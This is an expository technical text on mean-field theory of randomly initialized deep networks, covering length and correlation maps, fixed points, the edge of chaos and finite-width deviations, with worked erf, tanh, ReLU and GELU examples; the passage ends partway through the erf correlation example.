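# Length and distance propagation in random deep networks, and how closely finite networks follow mean-field theory

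## Random networks and the quantities followed from layer to layer

A deep neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every component. Training adjusts the weights and biases. A random network is one that has not been trained, so its weights and biases are still random numbers. It changes its inputs in a regular way from layer to layer, stretching or shrinking them and moving any two of them closer together or further apart. In very wide networks these changes are almost the same for every random draw of the weights and biases, and mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics, predicts them with simple recursions. In networks of ordinary size the recursions hold only approximately.

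Random networks matter in practice because nearly every training method is a variant of gradient descent that starts from one (Hanin, 2021, *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*). They also serve as a baseline, since any behavior found in a trained network but not in a random one comes from training.

### The model

In a fully connected network every neuron receives input from all neurons of the layer before. Let the network have L hidden layers (its depth) of N neurons each (its width). Neuron i of layer l receives the weighted sum

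hᵢˡ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼˡ φ(hⱼˡ⁻¹) + bᵢˡ,

or, for the whole layer at once, hˡ = Wˡ φ(hˡ⁻¹) + bˡ. The number hᵢˡ is the neuron's pre-activation. The activation function φ acts on each component separately. Common choices are tanh and the error function erf, both S-shaped curves that level off at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In the first layer the input vector x, with N₀ components, takes the place of φ(h⁰).

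All weights and biases are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. The weights have variance σ_w²/N (σ_w²/N₀ in the first layer) and the biases have variance σ_b², where σ_w² and σ_b² are free parameters. Each pre-activation includes a sum over N neurons, and without the division by N the variance of this sum would grow in proportion to the width. Each layer has its own weights, and a network applies the same weights to every input.

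Now send two inputs, 1 and 2, through one network, and write hᵢˡ(1) and hᵢˡ(2) for the pre-activations they cause. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, describe the geometry of the pair by the averages

q_ab = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ(a) hᵢ(b), with a and b each equal to 1 or 2,

where every layer has its own values. The quantity q₁₁ is the length of the first input in that layer and q₂₂ the length of the second. "Length" is the field's shorthand for the squared norm of the pre-activation vector divided by N, that is, the mean square of the pre-activations; for a single input it is simply q. The correlation c = q₁₂/√(q₁₁q₂₂) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, equal to 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The squared distance is

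d² = (1/N) Σᵢ [hᵢ(1) − hᵢ(2)]² = q₁₁ + q₂₂ − 2q₁₂,

as one sees by multiplying out the square. If both inputs have the same length q, this becomes d² = 2q(1 − c), so that distance and correlation then carry the same information.

### Why anyone follows them

If each layer multiplies a signal by a factor β, then L layers multiply it by β^L. Over a hundred layers, a factor of 1.1 per layer compounds to about 14,000, and a factor of 0.9 to less than 0.00003. The gradients used in training compound in the same way as they pass back through the layers.

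The standard recipes for random weights come from this observation. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, treated the network as linear, which is accurate for tanh when its arguments are small, and computed the variance of each layer's output. Every layer multiplies this variance by σ_w², which is N times the variance of a weight, so the signal keeps its size when σ_w² = 1. A common heuristic of the time drew weights uniformly between −1/√N and 1/√N, which gives σ_w² = 1/3, so the variance in a linear network falls by two thirds in every layer. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, trained tanh networks of width 64 with 32 hidden layers from σ_w² = 1/3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They ended at 11.35% accuracy, the same as guessing one digit every time.

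ReLU needs a larger weight variance because it sets half of the pre-activations to zero, which halves their mean square. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) therefore doubled the variance to σ_w² = 2 in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. Their 30-layer image classifier learned with this initialization but stalled completely with Glorot and Bengio's. At 22 layers both initializations worked, though the network with the doubled variance began to improve earlier.

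The distances between vectors matter as well as their lengths. If the distance between any two inputs shrinks in every layer, the deep layers hold nearly the same vector for a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck, and the output hardly depends on which picture the network received. If distances grow, two almost identical pictures end up far apart. Mean-field theory divides the possible values of σ_w² and σ_b² into an ordered phase, where small distances shrink, and a chaotic phase, where they grow. Very deep networks train best near the border between the two phases, called the edge of chaos.

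The early variance calculations average over all random draws of the weights. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, object that such variances need not describe the behaviour of any single network, which is what one trains. Kaiming He and colleagues also assume that the outputs of one layer are independent of each other, which is false from the second layer on. This assumption does not affect the average length, because independent weights with mean zero already remove the cross terms, but it matters a great deal when estimating how much individual networks differ.

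### The exact step from one layer to the next

One can say precisely what a single layer does, at any width. Hold the pre-activations of layer l − 1 fixed. The values φ(hⱼˡ⁻¹) are then ordinary constants, and the only randomness left in layer l is that of its own weights and biases, which are independent of everything earlier in the network. Each pre-activation is therefore a sum of independent Gaussian numbers with constant coefficients, and such a sum is itself Gaussian. Its mean is zero. The weight from neuron j contributes φ(hⱼˡ⁻¹)² σ_w²/N to its variance and the bias contributes σ_b², which gives in total

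Qˡ = σ_w² · (1/N) Σⱼ φ(hⱼˡ⁻¹)² + σ_b².

The right-hand side does not depend on i, so all neurons in the layer have the same variance. Different neurons use different rows of the weight matrix and different biases, so they are independent. Given the previous layer, the N pre-activations of a layer are therefore exactly N independent draws from one Gaussian distribution. Its variance Q, called the conditional variance, is an average over the N neurons of the previous layer.

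This holds exactly at any width. For example, suppose N = 4, σ_w² = 2, σ_b² = 0.05, and the previous layer's outputs are 0.5, −0.8, 0.1 and 0.6. Their mean square is 0.315, so each neuron of the next layer is Gaussian with variance 2 × 0.315 + 0.05 = 0.68.

For two inputs the same argument makes the pairs (hᵢ(1), hᵢ(2)) independent from neuron to neuron, each pair jointly Gaussian, with covariance

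Q₁₂ˡ = σ_w² · (1/N) Σⱼ φ(hⱼˡ⁻¹(1)) φ(hⱼˡ⁻¹(2)) + σ_b².

The difference of the two pre-activations is Gaussian too, with variance

Dˡ = σ_w² · (1/N) Σⱼ [φ(hⱼˡ⁻¹(1)) − φ(hⱼˡ⁻¹(2))]².

Here σ_b² has dropped out, because both inputs receive the same bias and the subtraction cancels it.

The previous layer determines Q completely. The length q is the mean square of the N random numbers that the layer then produces, so it varies around Q with a relative standard deviation of √(2/N), which is about 4.5% at width 1000 and 18% at width 64. D and d² are related in the same way.

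The exact step also lets us simulate random networks with little computation. We draw N Gaussian numbers with variance Q, apply φ, average the squares, and put the result into the formula above to get the next layer's Q. Caesar uses this method to follow pairs of inputs through networks of any width without creating a weight matrix. At width 1000, each layer takes two thousand random numbers instead of a million weights.

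### What mean-field theory replaces

Mean-field theory changes the exact step only by replacing the average of φ(hⱼ)² over a layer's N neurons with the expectation of φ(h)² for a Gaussian h of variance q. This makes the recursion deterministic. For one input, the recursion becomes the length map, which gives each layer's length from the previous layer's. The same replacement for two inputs gives the correlation map. The values these maps produce are the mean-field values.

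Poole and colleagues justify the substitution by self-averaging, meaning that in a wide layer, the spread of pre-activations across the neurons of one network should match the spread of a single neuron's pre-activation across many random networks. They use the same symbol for q and Q, which is harmless at infinite width because the two are equal there.

Hanin turned the assumption into a theorem for fixed depth and widths that tend to infinity. The crux is a formula for the variance of a layer average. For any function f of the pre-activations, the variance of (1/N) Σᵢ f(hᵢ) equals

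(1/N) Var f(h₁) + (1 − 1/N) Cov(f(h₁), f(h₂)).

The variance term shrinks as the layer widens, as it would for independent neurons. The covariance term has no factor that shrinks with width, so it vanishes only if two neurons in the same layer become independent in the limit. Hanin proves by induction over the layers that they do. Given the previous layer, the neurons are already independent, so any dependence between them must come from fluctuations of Q. Q is an average over the previous layer, and the preceding induction step shows that its fluctuations vanish.

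At finite width, the neurons of a layer remain somewhat dependent because they share one Q, which differs from network to network. In a network where Q is large, all pre-activations of the layer tend to be large in magnitude, so one large value makes others more likely. According to Hanin, Radford Neal, whose thesis founded the study of infinitely wide networks, wrongly inferred that two neurons are independent if the weights leading into them are.

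The dependence between two neurons appears in the covariance of their squares, while the ordinary correlation between them is exactly zero. In *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, Nica and Ortmann (2026) derive a general formula for this fourth-order dependence. For two different neurons it reduces to Cov(hᵢ², hₖ²) = Var(Q), which is of order 1/N when the depth is fixed. This variance is zero in the first layer, where the input alone determines Q, and accumulates in later layers. For a ReLU network of width 100, scaled so that Q has mean 1, their results give Q a variance of (1 + 5/100)⁸ − 1 ≈ 0.48 eight layers after the first, so the dependence is no longer weak.

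*Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a small example of how a sum of uncorrelated Gaussian variables can fail to be Gaussian. A Gaussian input X feeds two hidden neurons through weights that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each hidden value is X or −X, so the two are Gaussian, uncorrelated and always equal in absolute value. With the identity as activation function and random signs again as weights, the output is exactly zero half the time, which has probability zero for a Gaussian variable. Given the previous layer, pre-activations are exactly Gaussian only if the weights are Gaussian; for other weight distributions they are approximately Gaussian, by the central limit theorem.

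### From recurrent networks to deep ones

Researchers described random networks by a few averages before deep learning existed. Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018), in *Statistical Neurodynamics of Deep Networks*, trace the idea to work by Rozonoer in 1969 and by Shun-ichi Amari in 1970 and 1971. Amari called the approach statistical neurodynamics and applied it to recurrent networks, in which the neurons feed back on one another and update in discrete steps. In 1974 Amari found that, when neurons are either on or off, two states that differ in a fraction D of the neurons will differ in a fraction (2/π) arcsin √D one step later. A 1% difference, for example, grows to about 6% in one step.

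The derivation relies on the Gaussian argument above, which holds for only one step in a recurrent network. At the second step, the network applies the same weights to a state that already depends on them, so we can no longer treat that state as constant. Simulations agreed with the law even when it was applied repeatedly, but Amari still described justifying this repeated use as an unsolved problem in *Mathematical Neuroscience*, a later overview of the field. A deep feedforward network avoids this difficulty because each layer has new weights.

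Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, studied continuous-time recurrent networks. Their mean-field theory, exact for infinitely many neurons, predicts that the activity changes from stationary to chaotic at a critical value of the gain, which sets how strongly the neurons drive each other. Poole and colleagues applied the method to deep feedforward networks, treating depth as time, and introduced the maps in use today. In their simulations of tanh networks with 1000 neurons per layer, lengths and correlations were close to the predicted curves.

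Amari, Karakida and Oizumi noticed that in the limit of infinite width and depth, mean-field theory drives all pairs of different inputs to the same distance. A continuous curve of inputs would then become a set of separate points, all equally far apart, but a finite network maps a continuous curve to a continuous curve. They suspected that finite size explains the contradiction but left the question open. Caesar gives an example of how large the effect of finite size can be. In a typical tanh network of width 64, at variances for which mean-field theory keeps small distances constant, a hundred layers shrink the squared distance between two inputs by a factor of 14.

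Hanin's theorem guarantees that the gap between a random network and mean-field theory closes as the width grows at fixed depth, but it does not give the size of the gap for a particular finite network. For given N and L, how far is the length, correlation or distance in one random network from its mean-field value, and how likely is the gap to exceed a given size?

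## How the length of one input changes with depth

The length of a single input is the simplest quantity to follow through a random network. Its mean-field value comes from a recursion that depends only on the activation function and the weight and bias variances.

### The length map

If one layer has conditional variance Q, we can write its pre-activations as √Q z₁, …, √Q z_N, where each zⱼ is an independent standard Gaussian number (mean 0, variance 1). All N terms φ(√Q zⱼ)² in the exact step then have the same expectation, and putting it in place of their average gives the length map

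F(q) = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²,

where E is the average over a standard Gaussian z. Mean-field lengths obey qˡ⁺¹ = F(qˡ). The first hidden layer is an exception, because its weights act on the input itself. There q¹ = σ_w² q⁰ + σ_b², with q⁰ the mean square of the input's components. Poole and colleagues derived the map in this form in 2016. Later papers often call it the variance map or the kernel recursion.

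Over a single layer the map is right on average at any width, since the next layer's conditional variance, given the present Q, has expectation F(Q). In one network it scatters around F(Q). Over several layers the curvature of F matters as well, because the average of F over scattered lengths differs from F at the average length. If the graph of F is a straight line, this second error vanishes, and the mean length over all random draws follows the map at every width and depth. (All this requires that the expectation in F is finite. A later section takes up the conditions on φ.)

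The map also covers dropout, a training technique that sets each activation to zero with some probability and scales up the rest to compensate. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) shows that if each activation is kept with probability ρ, the map has the same form, with σ_w²/ρ in place of σ_w².

### Fixed points and the slope

When F(q) is plotted against q, the next layer's length is larger than the current one where the curve lies above the diagonal and smaller where it lies below. Where the curve crosses the diagonal, the length stays the same from layer to layer. Such a length is a fixed point of the map, written q*, with F(q*) = q*.

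If a length differs from the fixed point q* by a small amount x, the next layer's length differs from it by about F′(q*)·x, where F′(q*) is the slope of the curve at q*. After l layers the deviation is about F′(q*)ˡ times its original size, so it shrinks toward zero if the slope is between 0 and 1 and grows if the slope exceeds 1. Schoenholz and colleagues express the slope as a depth scale, ξ_q = −1/ln F′(q*), which is the number of layers in which a deviation shrinks by a factor of e. They iterated the map for tanh with many weight variances, starting from a length of 0.8. The deviations fell exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at rates that agreed well with the formula.

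The slope has a useful decomposition. For Gaussian averages, the derivative of E[f(√q z)] with respect to q equals ½E[f″(√q z)]. Setting f = φ² gives

F′(q) = σ_w² E[φ′(√q z)²] + σ_w² E[φ(√q z) φ″(√q z)].

At q*, the first term is the growth factor χ₁, which the next section derives. In mean-field theory, each layer multiplies a small squared distance between two inputs by χ₁. On the edge of chaos χ₁ = 1, so the slope there is 1 plus the second term, and the length is stable if the average of φφ″ is negative and unstable if it is positive. For tanh and erf, φ and φ″ have opposite signs everywhere, so the second term is negative and lengths settle even where distances do not. The second term is zero for ReLU, and positive for GELU and SiLU on part of the edge of chaos.

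*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) calls the slope the parallel susceptibility. A small change to an input along its own direction alters only its length, so the slope determines how much that change grows or shrinks at each layer.

### A worked example with erf

The error function allows a calculation by hand, because its expectation has a closed form:

E[erf(√q z)²] = (2/π) arcsin(2q/(1+2q)).

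The derivation uses the average of erf(u)·erf(u′), where u and u′ are zero-mean Gaussian numbers with variance q and correlation c. At c = 0 this average is zero, because erf is odd and the two numbers are independent. At c = 1 the two numbers are equal, so it is the average of erf(u)², which we want. Price's theorem, a rule for Gaussian averages, gives its derivative with respect to c as q times the average of erf′(u)·erf′(u′). Since erf′(u) = (2/√π)e^(−u²), that second average is a Gaussian integral equal to (4/π)/√((1+2q)² − 4q²c²). Integrating the derivative over c from 0 to 1 gives the arcsine.

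With σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.1, the map is F(q) = (4/π) arcsin(2q/(1+2q)) + 0.1. For an input that starts at q = 4, the fraction is 8/9, its arcsine is 1.095, and 4/π times that is 1.394. Adding 0.1 gives a length of 1.49 at the next layer. The table continues the calculation and adds a second input that starts at 0.01.

| Layer | Length, starting at 4 | Length, starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.01 |
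| 2 | 1.49 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

Both columns approach the fixed point q* ≈ 1.046. The two inputs differed in length by a factor of 400, but after seven layers their lengths differ by about 1%.

Differentiating the arcsine gives F′(q) = (8/π)/((1+2q)√(1+4q)), which is 0.36 at q*. In the first column, the deviation from q* is multiplied by 0.15 in the first step, then by 0.30, 0.34 and 0.35, and these factors approach the slope at q*. That slope describes only the last part of the approach, because the curvature of F matters more far from the fixed point. Near zero the slope is 2.5, so small lengths grow quickly, and the bias variance of 0.1 that every layer adds also increases them.

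In the same example, χ₁ is 1.12, so small squared distances grow by 12% per layer and the network is slightly chaotic. The φφ″ term adds −0.76, which lowers the slope of the length map to 0.36, so small deviations from the fixed-point length shrink.

### Saturating activation functions

If |φ| never exceeds 1, as for tanh and erf, F(q) never exceeds σ_w² + σ_b², so in the example even a very long input has a length of at most 2.1 in the second layer. For any bounded activation function, F starts at or above zero and remains bounded, so its curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. As Schoenholz and colleagues note, a fixed point therefore exists for any choice of the variances.

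The number of fixed points depends on the shape of F. For an odd function such as tanh, φ(h)² depends only on h². If it is a concave function of h² (its graph bends downwards), then F is also concave, because an average of concave functions is concave. This holds for tanh and erf. With any positive bias variance, a concave and bounded F starts above the diagonal and crosses it once, with a slope below 1, so every input ends at the same length. Without biases, zero is always a fixed point. For tanh it is the only one when σ_w² ≤ 1. When σ_w² > 1, short vectors grow and long ones shrink towards a second, positive fixed point.

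The length map is not concave for every monotonic activation function, although Poole and colleagues state that it is. The cube φ(h) = h³ is monotonic, but its map, F(q) = 15σ_w²q³ + σ_b², is convex. At σ_w² = 1 and zero bias, lengths below about 0.26 shrink towards zero with depth, and larger ones grow without bound.

*On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives a condition that does not need concavity. If σ_w² is small enough that F has a slope below 1 everywhere, F brings any two lengths closer together, so the lengths of all inputs converge to the same limit. For erf this requires σ_w² < π/4 ≈ 0.79. The example above, with σ_w² = 2, violates this condition but still converges, so the condition is not necessary.

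Neither argument covers every activation function. *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* constructs one whose length map has infinitely many stable fixed points. A layer with σ_w² = 1 and no bias multiplies the length q by E[φ(√q z)²]/q, and the construction makes this factor periodic in ln q. With a suitable σ_w², the factor crosses 1 repeatedly as q grows. Each downward crossing gives a stable fixed point, so the length in deep layers depends on the input's initial length.

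Poole and colleagues simulated tanh networks at a bias variance of 0.09 and three weight variances. Lengths that started at different values reached the fixed point q*, often within four layers. They also counted how many iterations the map needs to come within 1% of q*. That threshold applies only to the map, since single networks at their width of 1000 scatter by 4.5%. The simulations are an easy test of the theory because the map's slope is well below 1, so most of the error from one layer disappears within a few layers and little error builds up.

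The length takes more layers to settle near the end of the tanh edge of chaos where the bias variance goes to zero. There q* is small and, according to Caesar, 1 − F′(q*) is about 2q*. A deviation therefore takes roughly 1/(2q*) layers to fade, or ten layers at q* = 0.05 and fifty at q* = 0.01. Caesar's initialization gives the first layer a separate weight variance, so the input has length q* from the start and does not need to settle.

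### ReLU keeps any length

ReLU has the property φ(λh) = λφ(h) for every positive λ. It therefore has no scale of its own, and its expectation is E[φ(√q z)²] = q/2. The length map is a straight line,

F(q) = (σ_w²/2) q + σ_b²,

with the same slope σ_w²/2 everywhere. Roberts and colleagues distinguish four cases:

- For σ_w² < 2, lengths approach q* = σ_b²/(1 − σ_w²/2). With σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0.1, for example, q* is 0.2 and the deviation halves in each layer.
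- For σ_w² > 2, lengths grow exponentially.
- For σ_w² = 2 and zero bias, F(q) = q. Every length is a fixed point, and the length of the first hidden layer persists through all later ones.
- For σ_w² = 2 and a positive bias variance, each layer adds σ_b² to the length. At σ_b² = 0.1 a hundred layers add 10. The length has no fixed point, but it grows linearly and not exponentially.

The third case, the initialization of Kaiming He and colleagues, is the only one that keeps a positive length constant without pulling other lengths towards it. With depth, the length in an erf network approaches a value that does not depend on the input's length, whereas a ReLU network with zero bias preserves the ratio of two lengths. For an input x and its double 2x, this holds even at finite width, because every pre-activation of 2x is exactly twice that of x. The length of 2x is therefore four times that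 of x in every layer.

Because F′ = 1 at every length, the map also preserves deviations. If a random fluctuation makes the length 5% too large in one layer, the map keeps it 5% too large in all later layers. At finite width each layer adds another fluctuation, so the logarithm of the length follows a random walk, which a later section covers. An error in σ_w² is worse because it compounds. For example, dropout with a survival probability of 0.9 multiplies the length by 1/0.9 in each layer, or by about 38,000 over a hundred layers, unless one lowers σ_w² from 2 to 1.8.

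### Slow decay at the critical point of tanh

Tanh without biases and with σ_w² = 1 also has a slope of 1, but only at its fixed point q* = 0. Near zero, tanh h ≈ h − h³/3, so tanh² h ≈ h² − (2/3)h⁴. The fourth moment of a Gaussian number of variance q is 3q², which gives

F(q) ≈ q − 2q².

The linear term preserves the length and the quadratic term lowers it slightly. Taking reciprocals turns the recursion into addition, since 1/F(q) ≈ 1/q + 2. Each layer adds about 2 to the reciprocal of the length, so after l layers 1/q is close to 2l, and

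qˡ ≈ 1/(2l).

The length is about 0.005 in layer 100 and about 0.0005 in layer 1000. The starting length has little effect at these depths. Two inputs that begin with lengths 0.1 and 0.05 have reciprocals 10 and 20. After 100 layers the reciprocals are about 210 and 220, so the lengths differ by only about 5%. Roberts and colleagues derive the next term of the expansion, which for tanh is (5/24)·ln(l/l₀)/l², where the constant l₀ depends on the input. If l₀ is near 1, this term changes the length in layer 100 by about 2%.

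Their formula covers any smooth activation function with φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) ≠ 0. At σ_w² = 1/φ′(0)² and zero bias, the map near zero is q + a₁q², where

a₁ = φ‴(0)/φ′(0) + (3/4)(φ″(0)/φ′(0))².

If a₁ is negative, the length decays with depth l as 1/(|a₁| l), whatever the function does away from zero. Tanh and erf both have a₁ = −2, and the critical weight variance for erf is π/4. Sine has a₁ = −1, so its lengths in deep layers are twice as large as those for tanh and erf.

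How fast the length shrinks depends on how smooth the activation function is at zero. Murray, Abrol and Tanner (2021), in *Activation function design for deep networks*, find that lengths also go to zero for ELU at the critical weight variance without bias. ELU equals h for positive h and e^h − 1 for negative h. Because its second derivative jumps at zero, its length map is F(q) ≈ q − √(2/π) q^(3/2), with a q^(3/2) term in place of the quadratic one. The length then falls as 2π/l², which is about 0.0006 in layer 100, an eighth of the tanh value.

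Decay like 1/(2l) is slower than exponential decay, but it still leaves little signal in a very deep network. Murray and colleagues therefore object to the common advice to let the bias variance go to zero on the edge of chaos. A network that follows this advice eventually maps every input close to the origin. In their training experiments, a small but not too small bias variance gave the best results. For tanh on the edge of chaos, Caesar gives σ_b² ≈ (4/3)q*³ when the steady length q* is small, so a bias variance of only about 0.0002 keeps the length at 0.05.

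### GELU and SiLU have unstable lengths

GELU and SiLU (also called Swish) are smooth relatives of ReLU. GELU multiplies h by the probability that a standard Gaussian number is smaller than h, and SiLU is h/(1 + e^(−h)). Both have slope 1/2 at zero, so their critical point without bias lies at σ_w² = 4. Both also curve upwards there, which makes a₁ positive. For GELU, *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians* (2021) finds

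F(q) ≈ q + (6/π)q².

The quadratic term has the opposite sign from tanh's, so the fixed point at zero repels lengths instead of attracting them. Growth is slow at first. A length of 0.01 needs more than fifty layers to reach 1, because each layer lowers its reciprocal by at most 1.9. Growth then accelerates, and a layer multiplies a length of 1 by 1.7 and very large lengths by nearly 2.

The instability extends beyond this point. Along the GELU edge of chaos, each pair of variances has its own steady length q*, and according to Caesar the slope F′(q*) exceeds 1 for q* below about 3.6. A network initialized in this range preserves an input's length only if that length starts exactly at q*, and any deviation grows. Murray and colleagues note that rounding errors may be enough to carry the length away from a fixed point that does not attract, as is the case here.

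At the end of the unstable stretch the slope is exactly 1. For GELU this happens at q* = (3+√17)/2 ≈ 3.56, with σ_w² ≈ 1.98 and σ_b² ≈ 0.17. Roberts and colleagues call the fixed point half-stable, because lengths slightly above it drift towards it and lengths slightly below it drift away. SiLU has such a point at q* ≈ 14.3, with the directions reversed. For GELU a deviation of 0.1 changes by only about one millionth per layer, so the length barely changes in a network of any practical depth, much as with ReLU.

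Tanh shrinks lengths near zero and SiLU enlarges them, so a mixture might keep them nearly constant. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) test this idea in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*. They randomly assign each neuron one of the two functions, which stays fixed. In a wide layer, the expectation in the length map is the weighted average of the expectations for the two functions. For short vectors these are q − 2q² for tanh and q/4 + (3/16)q² for SiLU, so the quadratic terms cancel when 3 neurons in 35, or about 9%, use tanh. At this fraction, with σ_w² rescaled so that the linear term equals q, the length of a short vector stays nearly constant with depth, even though both functions are smooth. Their networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, had their best test performance near the predicted fraction.

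## How the distance between two inputs changes with depth

In a tanh or erf network, the length of every input's vector approaches the same value within a few layers. After that, two inputs' vectors can differ only in direction, so their correlation, or equivalently their distance, determines whether the output can depend on the input.

### The correlation map

The exact step gives the covariance of two inputs' pre-activations as an average over the neurons of the previous layer. Putting the expectation in place of that average, as in the length map, gives

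q₁₂ˡ⁺¹ = σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)] + σ_b².

Here u and u′ are zero-mean Gaussian variables with variances q₁₁ˡ and q₂₂ˡ and covariance q₁₂ˡ. One can build such a pair from two independent standard Gaussian variables z₁ and z₂ as u = √(q₁₁ˡ) z₁ and u′ = √(q₂₂ˡ) (c z₁ + √(1−c²) z₂), so their correlation c sets how much randomness they share. Dividing q₁₂ˡ⁺¹ by √(q₁₁ˡ⁺¹ q₂₂ˡ⁺¹) gives the correlation in the next layer.

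If both inputs already have the steady length q*, the correlation map becomes a function of c alone:

f(c) = (σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)] + σ_b²) / q*, with cˡ⁺¹ = f(cˡ).

Poole and colleagues work with this form because lengths converge much sooner than correlations. Two identical inputs have c = 1 and u = u′, so the numerator is F(q*) = q*, which gives f(1) = 1. A correlation of 1 is therefore a fixed point for every choice of the variances.

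Putting the expectation into the exact step for the distance, in which the shared bias cancels, gives

(d²)ˡ⁺¹ = σ_w² E[(φ(u) − φ(u′))²].

The bias still affects distances indirectly. It lengthens the vectors, which pushes tanh or erf into their flat parts, where different arguments give almost the same output. The bias affects the correlation directly. For an odd function such as tanh, two perpendicular inputs have E[φ(u)φ(u′)] = 0, so their correlation in the next layer is σ_b²/q*, which comes entirely from the shared biases.

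The recursion implies that if φ has Lipschitz constant K, meaning that |φ(u) − φ(u′)| is at most K|u − u′|, then one layer multiplies the squared distance by at most σ_w²K². For tanh, K is 1, so in mean-field theory no distance can grow when σ_w² ≤ 1.

### The growth factor

Suppose the two inputs are close together and have length q*. Then φ(u) − φ(u′) is approximately φ′(u)(u − u′). The difference u − u′ is Gaussian with variance d². Its covariance with u is q*(1−c) = d²/2, so its correlation with u is d/(2√q*), which goes to zero with d. For small distances u − u′ and u are thus nearly independent, and the expectation of the squared product splits into E[φ′(u)²] times d². Each layer therefore multiplies a small squared distance by the growth factor

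χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

The correlation map has slope χ₁ at c = 1, the same factor by which each layer multiplies a small squared distance. Price's theorem, which gave the erf formula for the length map, also gives f′(c) = σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(u′)], and this equals χ₁ at c = 1, where u = u′. The slope and the distance factor have to agree because 1 − c = d²/(2q*) at the steady length.

### The dual activation

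The correlation map contains a two-dimensional Gaussian average, and for most activation functions a direct calculation is awkward. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2017), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, give a tool that turns it into a power series. They define the dual activation of φ as

φ̂(c) = E[φ(X) φ(Y)],

where X and Y are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation c. The series comes from the Hermite polynomials h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2 and so on, which are orthonormal for Gaussian averages. For correlated arguments, E[h_m(X) h_n(Y)] is cⁿ if m = n and zero otherwise. If φ = Σ aₙhₙ, all mixed terms of the product therefore vanish and

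φ̂(c) = Σ aₙ² cⁿ.

To use this at any length, one expands the function φ(√q* z) instead of φ(z). The correlation map is then

f(c) = p₀ + p₁c + p₂c² + p₃c³ + …,

with pₙ = σ_w²aₙ²/q* for n ≥ 1 and p₀ = (σ_w²a₀² + σ_b²)/q*. No coefficient is negative, and they add up to 1 because f(1) = 1. The growth factor is the slope at 1, so it equals Σ n pₙ, the average degree of the series.

This formula shows what decides whether small distances grow. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives

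χ₁ − 1 = (p₂ + 2p₃ + 3p₄ + …) − p₀.

The bracket contains only the nonlinear part of the activation function, which pushes inputs apart. The constant p₀ comes from the biases and the mean output of the activation function, which are the same for all inputs, and it pulls inputs together. For a linear function without biases, the only nonzero coefficient is p₁ = 1, so the correlation map is f(c) = c. For tanh or erf without biases, p₀ is zero, so χ₁ exceeds 1 whenever the steady length is positive.

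### Order, chaos and the edge between them

Since no coefficient is negative, f is convex between 0 and 1 and so lies on or above its tangent at c = 1. If χ₁ ≤ 1, this tangent lies on or above the diagonal for c < 1, and so does f. Every correlation then rises from layer to layer towards 1. The case χ₁ < 1 is the ordered phase, in which the gap between the correlation and 1 is multiplied at each layer by a factor that approaches χ₁.

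If χ₁ > 1, the curve lies below the diagonal just to the left of 1. At c = 0 its value is p₀ ≥ 0, so it must meet the diagonal again at some c* < 1. This is the chaotic phase, in which nearly identical inputs separate until their correlation falls to c*, and inputs with a correlation below c* move closer together until it rises to c*. In both cases the squared distance settles at d² = 2q*(1 − c*).

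Daniely and colleagues prove that, in networks without biases and with a steady length, all correlations strictly between −1 and 1 converge to one common limit for every activation function other than the identity and its negative. Positive biases only raise p₀, and the argument still holds. The same mathematics describes the survival of family names. If each member of a family has n children with probability pₙ, then c* is the probability that the family dies out, and χ₁ is the average number of children. The family is certain to die out when that average is below 1.

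Poole and colleagues describe a further region at large weight variance, where the weights dominate the biases and c* = 0. But when the bias variance is positive, the map satisfies f(0) ≥ σ_b²/q* > 0, so c* approaches zero as the weight variance grows but never reaches it.

The edge of chaos is the line χ₁ = 1. Solving χ₁ = 1 together with the fixed-point condition for the length gives both variances as functions of q*, as Caesar writes them:

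σ_w² = 1/E[φ′²] and σ_b² = q* − E[φ²]/E[φ′²],

with both averages at length q*. For erf this becomes

σ_w² = (π/4)√(1+4q*) and σ_b² = q* − ½√(1+4q*) · arcsin(2q*/(1+2q*)).

The line starts at σ_w² = π/4 with zero bias and moves to larger variances as q* grows. At σ_b² = 0.1 it passes through σ_w² ≈ 1.55, where q* ≈ 0.73. For tanh, the line passes through σ_w² ≈ 1.95 at σ_b² = 0.09. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) proves that a class of S-shaped functions including tanh has a point on the edge of chaos for every bias variance.

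### The erf example continued

The erf network with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.1 lies to the chaotic side of that line. The calculation that gave its length map also gives its dual activation, by stopping the integral at c instead of 1:

E[erf(u) erf(u′)] = (2/π) arcsin(2qc/(1+2q)).

With q* = 1.046 the correlation map is

f(c) = 1.217 arcsin(0.677c) + 0.096.

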